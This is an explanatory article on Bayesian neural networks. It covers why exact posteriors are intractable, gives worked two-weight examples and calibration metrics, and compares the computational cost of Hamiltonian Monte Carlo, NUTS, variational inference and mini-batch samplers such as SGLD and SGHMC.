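# Bayesian neural networks: why variational inference and MCMC are hard to scale, and what comparisons of posterior quality have shown

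## Why can the posterior of a neural network not be computed exactly?

Ordinary training searches for a single setting of a neural network's weights that fits the training data. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a probability distribution over all settings, uses the data to reweight them, and predicts by averaging over the settings that remain plausible. Where the data allow many different functions, the predictions spread out, and that spread measures what the network has not learned.

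Since the idea was proposed in the early 1990s, nobody has been able to carry out the averaging exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. Some use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through weight space that visits settings in proportion to their probability if it runs long enough. Others use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true posterior by optimisation.

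### Bayes' rule for a network with two weights

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights are $w$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

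The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the sum of the likelihood times the prior over every possible setting of the weights. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

A very small regression network shows where the trouble starts. It has one input $x$, two weights $u$ and $v$, and the output $f(x) = v \tanh(ux)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that observed outputs carry normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The training set is a single observation: at $x = 1$ the output was 1. Up to a constant, the posterior is then

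$$\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2} - \frac{v^2}{2} - 2\,(1 - v\tanh u)^2\right)$$

Two settings of the weights are easy to compare. At $u = 1$, $v = 1$ the network outputs 0.76 and the exponent is −1.11. At $u = 2$, $v = 1$ the output is 0.96, which fits better, but the prior penalises the larger weight and the exponent falls to −2.50. The first setting is therefore about four times as probable as the second. MCMC depends on the fact that this ratio does not involve $p(D)$.

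Turning ratios into probabilities does require $p(D)$. The integral over $v$ works out by hand, because the output is linear in $v$. What remains is

$$p(D) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\tanh^2 u}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2} - \frac{2}{1+4\tanh^2 u}\right) du$$

Here the weight $u$ sits inside a tanh, which sits inside both a square root and an exponential, and no standard rule of integration applies. The nonlinearity, which neural networks need to be useful, prevents a closed-form solution. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) note in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the integral for a network's predictions has no closed form either.

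### Why a grid does not help

With two weights, we can approximate $p(D)$ without a formula. Numerical integration on a grid gives $p(D) \approx 0.20$ for the example. With ten values for each weight, the grid has 100 points, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

A grid with ten values for each of $d$ weights has $10^d$ points, and computing the posterior on it requires a pass through the whole training set at each point. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) called the exact Bayesian method "correct, but intractable", and its test network had only 521 weights. The grid for that network would have $10^{521}$ points, while the observable universe holds roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. ResNet-18, a modest image classifier by current standards, has 11.2 million weights in the version that *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer,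 2026) lists among recent sampling experiments. Its grid would have $10^{11{,}200{,}000}$ points, and even two values per weight would leave about $10^{3.4 \text{ million}}$. With ten values per weight, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more weights in the same time.

Nearly all of those evaluations would be wasted, since most settings fit the data so badly that they add almost nothing to the integral. Evaluating only the regions where the posterior is high would be enough, but no formula gives their location, and a large network has many of them. Even the two-weight network has a pair, because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves its output unchanged. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes the posterior as high-dimensional and highly nonconvex, and attributes the intractability mainly to the evidence integral.

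### The model average and the MAP solution

The purpose of the posterior is prediction. For a new input $x$, the model average, also known as the posterior predictive distribution, weights each network's prediction by that network's posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

In practice, the sum on the right approximates the integral with an average over $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ drawn from the posterior. Its accuracy depends on how well these draws represent the posterior.

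Ordinary training avoids the integral by looking for the MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution, the weights with the highest posterior density. Since $p(D)$ is the same for every $w$, the search can ignore it. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum of a data-fit term and a penalty on large weights, which is the usual training loss with weight decay. Jospin and colleagues describe training without regularisation as maximum likelihood estimation and training with it as MAP estimation.

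In the two-weight example the MAP solution is $u \approx 0.79$, $v \approx 0.96$, together with its mirror image. Numerical integration gives the model average for comparison:

| | at $x = 1$, the training input | at $x = 3$, outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the MAP solution | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Mean output over the posterior | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation of the output over the posterior | 0.44 | 0.60 |

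The MAP solution gives one number at $x = 3$ and no indication that this input differs from $x = 1$. The posterior gives a lower prediction and a spread more than a third wider than at $x = 1$. One observation at $x = 1$ cannot determine how steep the curve is, so networks whose predictions are close there diverge further out.

People who want a Bayesian network mostly want the last row of the table. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and which more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. In the example, the noise of 0.5 is aleatoric and the spread of 0.60 is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split depends on the choice of model and input features, so the same variability can count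 as either kind. The distinction is still useful in practice. Jospin and colleagues describe active learning, in which a system asks a human to label the examples on which sampled networks disagree most, because those are the ones a new label would help with.

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal argued in the early 1990s that searching for a single "optimal" weight vector makes overfitting more likely, and that averaging many networks sampled from the posterior avoids it without a separate validation set.

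### Deep ensembles and dataset shift

Deep ensembles are a very successful alternative to Bayesian neural networks and need relatively little computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of one network, each trained from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016) proposed the method as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. Five copies are common, with diminishing returns beyond that, and the computation and storage required grow in proportion to the number of copies.

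A deep ensemble uses the formula for the sampled model average, with $M$ trained networks in place of $M$ posterior draws. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues treat it as an approximation to the model average. Sommer and Rügamer consider it a strong baseline, but a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases. In the two-weight network, if the training loss includes the prior's penalty, every run ends at the MAP solution or its mirror image. Both compute the same function, so the ensemble's spread at $x = 3$ is exactly zero, while the posterior's is 0.60. In large networks, separate runs reach different functions, which give the ensemble its spread.

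Uncertainty matters most when a model is used on data that differ from its training data, a difference called dataset shift. In covariate shift, only the inputs change and the relation between input and output stays the same, as when the small network has to predict at $x = 3$. A common test for images applies corruptions such as blur or noise, at rising severity, to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

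In the example, the model average becomes less certain as inputs move away from the training data, but only up to a point. At $x = 300$ the spread is just 0.69, because tanh has flattened out and moving further changes nothing. How uncertain the posterior is far from the data depends on the architecture and the prior as well as on the distance.

### Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error

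Comparisons of these methods on classification tasks rely mostly on three scores. Accuracy is the share of top predictions that are correct. Log-likelihood here is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer on test examples; zero is perfect, and lower values are worse. Calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

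Suppose a model sorts ten images into two classes. On five images its confidence is 90%, and it gets three right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. On the other five its confidence is 60%, and it gets four right, a gap of 0.2 in the other direction. Each bin holds half the images, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Call this model A, and compare it with two others that also get seven images right:

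| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five images (three right), 60% on five (four right) | 70% | 0.25 | −0.79 |
| B | 70% on all ten (seven right) | 70% | 0 | −0.61 |
| C | 99% on seven (all right), 51% on three (all wrong) | 70% | 0.16 | −0.22 |

A low calibration error alone is weak evidence of a good posterior. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Model C is nearly certain on all the predictions it gets right and on no others. It has a higher calibration error than B but a much better log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that such rules reward both calibration and sharpness. Calibration error also depends on the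 binning. If all ten of model A's predictions go in one bin, the average confidence is 75% and the accuracy is 70%, so the error drops from 0.25 to 0.05 although no prediction has changed.

### The first approximations

*A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on network weights and outputs. It belongs to one of three lines of work from the early 1990s that set the pattern for later approximations. Its method, the Laplace approximation, trains the network to one locally best setting of the weights and then places a Gaussian distribution around it, with a width in each direction that matches the curvature of the posterior at that point. The method also estimates the evidence $p(D)$, which MacKay used to compare models. The evidence penalises networks that are more flexible than the data warrant, and it correlated well with performance on new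 data for models well matched to the problem.

A full Gaussian records how every weight varies with every other, so the number of values it stores grows with the square of the number of weights. It needs about 136,000 values for 521 weights and would need about 63 trillion for ResNet-18.

Hinton and van Camp stored only two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance, and adjusted both during training instead of fitting the Gaussian afterwards. They justified this with information theory. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise takes few bits to describe, so the training loss adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the number needed to describe the errors. This method is now called variational inference with a factorised Gaussian, an approximation that gives each weight its own independent normal distribution.

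Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. The best of five runs, chosen by the training objective, had 0.286 times the squared error of guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network without any penalty and 0.317 with the best ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called these results preliminary, and an improvement of 0.03 over weight decay on one data set is small. The exact calculation also worked only for networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer and linear outputs.

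Both methods assume a shape for the posterior. Hinton and van Camp conceded that the main advantage of Monte Carlo methods was that they need no such assumption. Neal's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied hybrid Monte Carlo, now known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that uses gradients and a momentum variable to make long moves through weight space. Neal showed that it beat samplers based on simple random walks. Large networks gave good results on small data sets, provided that the priors suited large networks, so a Bayesian modeller did not need to shrink the network to match the data.

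Variational methods took longer to become general. Early versions worked for a few simple networks. In 2011, *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves) presented a stochastic version that applies to most architectures.

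## Why is full-data Markov chain Monte Carlo so expensive?

MCMC needs only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it never has to compute the evidence $p(D)$. However, each ratio requires a calculation over the entire training set, and exploring a neural network's posterior takes a huge number of these calculations. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior of a small image classifier, they needed about 61 million passes over the training images, compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network.

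### The Metropolis rule

The simplest samplers move through weight space by trial and error. From the current weights $w$, the sampler proposes new weights $w'$, for example by adding a little random noise to every weight. It then accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(D \mid w')\,p(w')}{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}\right)$$

If the sampler rejects the proposal, it stays at $w$ and counts $w$ again in its averages. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published this rule in 1953 for simulating molecules.

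The two-weight network from the previous section shows why the rule works. The setting $u = 1$, $v = 1$ is about four times as probable as $u = 2$, $v = 1$, so the sampler accepts a proposed move from the first to the second with probability of about 0.25 and always accepts the move back. If it spends four times as long at the first setting, equal numbers of moves go in each direction and the proportions stay the same. The same balance holds between every pair of settings, so a long run visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

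The likelihood $p(D \mid w')$ is a product with one factor per training example, so each decision to accept or reject $w'$ requires running the network on the whole training set.

Proposals made by adding random noise also explore the distribution slowly. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, gives the example of two strongly correlated variables whose distribution is ten times as wide in one direction as in the other. To keep a reasonable acceptance rate, the proposed steps must be about as small as the narrow width. Ten such steps in a straight line would cross the wide direction. But because random steps have no consistent direction, the distance covered grows only with the square root of their number, so the crossing takes about 100 accepted steps.

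### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo step by step

HMC avoids this wandering by giving the sampler momentum. Physicists introduced it in 1987 for simulations of quarks and gluons. The method treats the weights as the position of a frictionless puck on a hilly surface, whose height is the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior:

$$E(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Probable weights lie in the valleys. Each weight gets a momentum variable, and the vector $r$ collects them all. The total energy is $H(w, r) = E(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$, the height plus the energy of motion. To produce one sample, HMC does the following:

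1. Draw a fresh momentum for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the puck's motion for $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w)$$

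3. Accept the end point $(w', r')$ with probability $\min\left(1, \exp(H(w, r) - H(w', r'))\right)$. Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

Frictionless motion conserves total energy, so an exact simulation would never lead to a rejection. The leapfrog method takes finite steps, which introduce small energy errors that the accept/reject step corrects for. Without the fresh momentum in step 1, the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the sampler could never climb much higher than its starting energy.

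One leapfrog step in the two-weight network shows the benefit. From $u = 1$, $v = 1$ with momentum $(1, 0)$, a step of size 0.5 moves the weights to $u = 1.43$, $v = 0.97$. The height rises from 1.11 to 1.52, but the energy of motion falls from 0.50 to 0.15, so the total rises only from 1.61 to 1.67. HMC accepts this move with probability 0.94. The simple Metropolis rule, which uses only the height, would accept it with probability 0.67.

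HMC's advantage over the random walk grows when the sampler has to travel further. Neal compared the two on a distribution with 100 independent variables, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. HMC used 150 leapfrog steps per sample, and the random walk got the same computing time. HMC rejected 13% of its proposals, compared with 75% for the random walk. For most variables, HMC's estimate of the mean had about a tenth of the random walk's error.

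The main computation in each leapfrog step is the gradient $\nabla E(w)$. Neighbouring steps can share a gradient evaluation, so $L$ steps need about $L$ gradients. Each gradient, like the likelihood, is a sum over all the training examples, so one sample takes about $L$ passes over the training set.

### 61 million passes over CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They chose that number because it divides evenly among their 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

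To set the length of each simulated trajectory, they started from a case with an exact answer. If the posterior of a weight were a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, the weight would swing back and forth like a pendulum:

$$w(t) = w(0)\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, r(0)\sin(t/\alpha)$$

After a quarter swing, at $t = \pi\alpha/2$, the first term vanishes and the weight equals $\alpha\, r(0)$. This value depends only on the fresh momentum, so it is an independent draw from the distribution. A longer trajectory can waste computation, since a full swing returns the weight to where it began. A real posterior has different widths in different directions, so no single trajectory length is a quarter swing for all of them. Izmailov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the prior's standard deviation, arguing that in large networks the prior mostly determines the scale of the posterior.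 Their samples supported this, as most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior.

The prior variance was 1/5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.447 and a trajectory length of $\pi \times 0.447 / 2 \approx 0.702$. With a step size of 0.00001, one trajectory takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needs a gradient over all 40,960 images.

They ran three chains, meaning independent runs from different random starting weights. Each chain produced 50 samples to discard as burn-in, the period before a chain settles down, and then 240 samples to keep. The total is

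$$3 \times (50 + 240) \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million passes.}$$

A single sample took about an hour on the 512 TPUs, even though they processed around 800,000 images per second. A chain of 290 samples therefore took about 12 days.

The same study trained the same network with several methods that need less computation, allowing a direct comparison of compute. The table includes stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that estimates its gradients from small batches of data.

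| Method | Passes over the training data | HMC's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 500 | 122,000 |
| Variational inference with a factorised Gaussian, including pretraining | 800 | 76,000 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 2,400 |
| SGLD, five chains | 50,000 | 1,200 |
| HMC, three chains | 61 million | 1 |

Much of the gap comes from HMC taking only one leapfrog step per pass through the data. Ordinary training used batches of 80 images, so it updated the weights 512 times per pass.

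The cost also depends on the prior. For the IMDB task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Izmailov and colleagues used a different network and a prior variance of 1/40. The narrower prior shortened the trajectory to 24,836 steps, but three chains of 450 samples still required about 34 million passes.

Izmailov and colleagues presented HMC as a tool for studying posteriors but called it impractical for most applications. Researchers have since used their samples as a stand-in for the true posterior. A later section covers whether the chains converged.

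### Why not take larger steps?

A trajectory of the same length needs a tenth of the gradients if the steps are ten times as large, but larger steps make the leapfrog simulation less accurate, so the sampler rejects more proposals. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by running HMC for 50 iterations at each of four step sizes. The last column of the table below divides the gradients per proposal by the acceptance rate.

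| Step size | Gradients per proposal | Average acceptance rate | Gradients per accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | 97,000 |
| 0.00005 | 14,050 | 46.3% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7,025 | 22.2% | 32,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1,405 | 12.5% | 11,000 |

By this count, the smallest step appears to need the most computation, but the acceptance rates are hard to interpret because the chains in this test moved to every proposed point, whatever its acceptance probability. A chain with too large a step could therefore drift away from the posterior. That probably happened at the largest step size, where the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions fell to −0.895, against −0.331 at the smallest step. The 12.5% acceptance rate therefore probably describes a region that a correct sampler would rarely visit. The two middle settings scored about −0.341, only slightly worse than the smallest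 step, which suggests that a step of 0.00005 might have reduced the computation by about a factor of three. Even then, HMC would have needed around 20 million passes.

An average acceptance rate can also hide a serious failure. Neal considers a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, where each leapfrog step of size $\varepsilon$ multiplies the position and momentum by a fixed matrix. If $\varepsilon < 2\sigma$, the simulated path stays bounded. If $\varepsilon > 2\sigma$, one of the matrix's eigenvalues has magnitude greater than 1, the energy error grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the sampler rejects almost everything. With many variables, the narrowest direction of the distribution limits the step size, while the widest direction determines how far the sampler must travel. HMC therefore needs many steps whenever the posterior is much wider in some directions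 than in others.

The largest stable step size can also differ between regions of weight space. A step size that works well where the chain starts may be unstable in another region that holds much of the posterior probability. The chain then rarely enters that region, and when it does, it gets stuck there for a very long time. A run that never enters the region can appear to be working and still give a badly wrong answer. Neal recommends drawing the step size at random for each trajectory, so that some trajectories use a small enough step.

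Izmailov and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU activation function, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth one (Swish) and found that this raised acceptance rates. They also turned off data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, because it would make the energy change at random from one evaluation to the next.

### How the cost grows with the number of weights

The step size must also shrink as a network grows, because every weight adds its own energy error to the total. Suppose the error from one weight is of order $h^\nu$ for a step of size $h$. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel, leaving an average of order $h^{2\nu}$. With $d$ weights the total is of order $d\,h^{2\nu}$. The acceptance rate stays constant only if this total does, so the step size must shrink in proportion to $d^{-1/(2\nu)}$.

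Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, use this argument to recover the classic results for two samplers. The exponent $\nu$ is 1 for a random walk and 3 for the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which takes one leapfrog step and then draws a new momentum. For HMC, the energy error over a trajectory of fixed length is of order $h^2$, so the same reasoning gives a step size proportional to $d^{-1/4}$. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved this result in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*.

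The step size $h$ determines how many steps a sampler needs to cross the distribution. HMC needs about $1/h$ steps because it keeps moving in one direction. The other two samplers need about $1/h^2$ because they change direction at random after every step. The last column of the table assumes that the compute needed for a pass over the data is proportional to the number of weights.

| Sampler | Step size | Steps to cross the distribution | Steps for 100 times as many weights | Total computation for 100 times as many weights |
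|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | $d^{-1/2}$ | $d$ | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as much |
| Langevin | $d^{-1/6}$ | $d^{1/3}$ | 4.6 times as many | 460 times as much |
| HMC | $d^{-1/4}$ | $d^{1/4}$ | 3.2 times as many | 320 times as much |

HMC's step size shrinks faster than Langevin's, but HMC still comes out ahead because it doesn't double back.

Beskos and colleagues also found that HMC is most efficient in high dimensions at an acceptance rate of 65.1%. A higher rate means the steps are smaller than necessary, and a lower one means too many trajectories are rejected. The 72.2% that Izmailov and colleagues measured at their chosen step size is fairly close to this optimum.

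These results assume that the variables are independent and identically distributed. The weights of a neural network are neither, so real networks can scale worse. The number of weights alone also does not explain why each sample takes so much computation. For a million weights, $d^{1/4}$ is only about 32, but the ResNet-20 needed 70,248 steps per sample. Most of those steps must be due to the posterior's shape, particularly directions in which a tiny change to the weights makes the fit to the data much worse.

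### The No-U-Turn Sampler

HMC users have to choose a step size and a trajectory length, and Neal considers HMC harder to tune than a simple Metropolis sampler. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman published in 2014, automates both choices. It adjusts the step size during warm-up. For each sample, it extends the trajectory until the path begins to turn back, then picks a point from the path.

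NUTS saves people's time, but it still needs a full-data gradient for every leapfrog step, and it makes the amount of computation harder to predict. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, ran NUTS on small networks with the usual cap of 1,024 gradients per sample, and it almost always used nearly that many. A chain with 100 warm-up samples and 1,000 kept samples therefore used about 1.1 million gradients.

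Sommer and colleagues used networks that are tiny by modern standards. One experiment used two hidden layers of 16 units each on a protein data set. Training the ensemble of starting networks took 12 minutes, and sampling with NUTS took another 153 minutes. For a network with 5,426 weights on a different data set, NUTS needed several hours. They did not run it on their larger networks, which had up to 106,190 weights, because they estimated that it would take weeks. Sampling time also grew at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples. In principle it should grow in direct proportion, and they suspect the difference arises because hardware slows down as the data outgrow fast memory.

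### A measured comparison with variational inference

Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations that NUTS and variational inference with a factorised Gaussian used to fit the same networks. Variational inference needed about a hundredth as many. This result held across three software packages, and the operation counts of both methods grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network and of the data set. But as networks grew, the running time per sample of NUTS rose much more steeply than the running time per pass of variational inference.

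The networks in this test had one to five hidden layers of 25 to 200 units. The default network, with three layers of 50, has only about 5,300 weights. Klein used a toy problem with one input variable and ran everything on a 16-core processor. NUTS drew 50 samples after 100 warm-up steps, and variational inference made 150 passes over the data. Klein notes that these runs were too short for either method to converge, so the factor of 100 reflects the chosen run lengths as well as the methods. On CIFAR-10, where Izmailov and colleagues ran both methods for much longer, the factor was about 76,000.

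Klein also found that both methods spent most of their time moving data between memory and processor. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory speed would therefore help less than its specifications suggest.

### Storing the samples and predicting with them

Full-data MCMC also requires a lot of storage after sampling ends, because it produces hundreds or thousands of sets of weights. One set for ResNet-18 takes up about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a thousand take up about 45 gigabytes.

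Many researchers reduce the burden by thinning, which means keeping only, say, every tenth or hundredth sample. Sommer and Rügamer argue against this except for extremely large networks, because disk space is cheap and thinning discards samples without checking which ones matter. Estimating the probability of rare outcomes may take more samples than estimating an average, and nobody knows in advance what the samples will be used for.

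Prediction is the harder problem, because averaging over the samples requires running the network once per sample for every new input. The HMC samples for CIFAR-10 require 720 runs per image, while a deep ensemble typically needs five or ten. Sommer and Rügamer compared published Bayesian networks and found that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even if ten processor cores share the work. They estimated this by counting network runs rather than timing them, and the estimate leaves out the time to load samples from disk when they do not all fit in memory.

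Sommer and Rügamer see the computing resources needed for prediction as the main practical bottleneck once sampling is fast. They favour distillation, which compresses a large set of samples into a smaller one that predicts about as well, and they describe it as a research direction. For very large models, they suggest sampling only some of the weights. In one experiment they cite, the sampler varied only 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a version of the language model Llama 3. At four bytes per weight, each sample then takes up about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 32.

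Their view that sampling can be fast is based on newer methods than full-data HMC. They report that when each chain starts from a trained network, sampling now takes about as long as training that network, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Many of these samplers skip the accept/reject step, and those for larger data sets also estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples.

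## What changes when the sampler uses mini-batches?

A mini-batch is a small random sample of the training set. Ordinary training computes each gradient from one mini-batch, and a sampler can do the same. With batches of 100 from 50,000 training examples, 500 steps process as much data as one full-data gradient.

Mini-batches reduce the computation per step but introduce two errors. First, the accept/reject step needs the likelihood of the whole training set, so mini-batch samplers usually leave it out, and nothing then corrects the error from the finite step size. Second, each batch gradient differs at random from the full-data gradient, and this noise changes the distribution that the sampler converges to.

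Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, measured how mini-batches affect speed and accuracy on two image classifiers with 61,706 and 96,658 weights. Their sampler, sequential Monte Carlo, moves a population of weight settings through weight space and replaces improbable ones with copies of probable ones. With HMC moves, it ran about 24 times as fast on batches of 500 images as on the full data. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.6% on handwritten digits and from 89.6% to 88.1% on pictures of clothing. Switching to the full data for the last tenth of the run recovered most of the lost accuracy and still took about a seventh of the time of a full-data run.

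### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

SGLD, the simplest mini-batch sampler, is ordinary training with added noise. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed this update for a training set of $N$ examples and batches of $n$:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(w) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\right) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon)$$

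The factor $N/n$ scales the batch's contribution to the size of the full training set. Without $\eta$, the update is stochastic gradient descent towards the MAP solution. The noise $\eta$ keeps the weights from settling there. One leapfrog step of size $h$ with fresh momentum gives the same update with $\varepsilon = h^2$, so step sizes here correspond to the squares of those used for HMC.

The two kinds of noise shrink at different rates. The injected noise has variance $\varepsilon$. Batch noise has variance $(\varepsilon/2)^2 V$, where $V = N^2 s^2/n$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. A step size ten times smaller therefore cuts the injected noise by a factor of 10 and the batch noise by a factor of 100. For the sampler to follow the posterior, the injected noise must dominate, which requires

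$$\frac{\varepsilon N^2 s^2}{4n} \ll 1$$

With $N = 50{,}000$, $n = 100$ and $s^2 = 1$, the left side equals 1 at $\varepsilon = 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so the step size has to be well below that. The limit is proportional to $1/N^2$, so doubling the data with the same batch size divides it by four.

A single weight with a normal posterior of variance $\sigma^2$ separates the two errors exactly. If the batch noise has constant variance, SGLD at a fixed step size settles into a distribution with variance

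$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + \varepsilon V/4}{1 - \varepsilon/(4\sigma^2)}$$

The numerator comes from batch noise and the denominator from skipping the accept/reject step. Welling and Teh's approximation for the posterior variance, $1/(Ns^2)$, gives a standard deviation of 0.0045 for this weight. Many weights are much less certain. In the ResNet-20 that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, most had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's 0.447. SGLD needs about (width)²/$\varepsilon$ steps to cross a given width by random walk. The table shows how many passes over the data this takes for each width, along with both errors for the narrow weight.

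| Step size $\varepsilon$ | Extra variance from skipping accept/reject | Extra variance from batch noise | Passes to cross a width of 0.0045 | Passes to cross a width of 0.447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000016 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| 0.000000016 | 0.02% | 10% | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 0.0000000016 | 0.002% | 1% | 25 | 250,000 |

In this example, batch noise causes 500 times as much error as the missing accept/reject step, a factor of $N/n$, the number of batches in the training set. Each tenfold gain in accuracy also takes ten times as many passes through the data. Welling and Teh noted that crossing even a well-scaled posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, or about one pass through the whole data set, and concluded that their method was "not a silver bullet".

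"Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics" proposes shrinking the step size towards zero, slowly enough that the steps sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The errors from mini-batch gradients and from the finite step size then vanish in the limit. Early in the run, batch noise dominates and the method behaves like ordinary training. Later, the injected noise dominates and the method becomes a sampler. The chain moves more slowly as the step size shrinks, so practitioners often stop shrinking it and accept some bias.

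On a signal-separation model fitted to brain recordings, SGLD drew 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while a full-data Langevin sampler with an accept/reject step took 9,000 seconds to draw 100,000. Welling and Teh compared the two sets of samples visually and found them very similar. The model had only ten input channels, far from the scale of a neural network.

### Adding momentum and friction

SGLD picks a new direction at every step, so it has the random walk that HMC was meant to avoid. Running HMC with mini-batch gradients does not solve this, as Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. They compare the batch noise to a random wind blowing on the frictionless puck. The noise keeps adding energy that nothing removes, so the distribution of the weights spreads out towards a uniform one. An accept/reject step can correct this error, but it needs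 the full data, and long trajectories between checks lead to many rejections.

Their solution is friction, which drains energy at the rate that the noise supplies it. The resulting method, SGHMC, keeps a velocity $v$ for each weight:

$$v \leftarrow (1-f)\,v - \ell\,\nabla \tilde{E}(w) + \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; 2(f-\hat{b})\,\ell\right), \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

Here $\nabla\tilde{E}$ is the batch estimate of the gradient of $E$, $\ell$ is the learning rate and $f$ is the friction. The term $\hat{b}$ estimates how much noise the batches already add, so that the sampler injects only the remainder. The exact amount is $\ell V/2$, but estimating $V$ takes a lot of computation for a large network. The simplest choice is therefore $\hat{b} = 0$, which leaves the batch noise uncorrected, though this noise is negligible when $\ell$ is small enough. Without the injected noise, the update is stochastic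 gradient descent with momentum.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks, adding artificial noise to the gradient. SGHMC came close to the true distribution without an accept/reject step, while the version without friction was far from it. They also trained a network with 100 hidden units on handwritten digits, using batches of 500. SGHMC reached a low test error much faster than SGLD, and both samplers ended with lower error than ordinary training.

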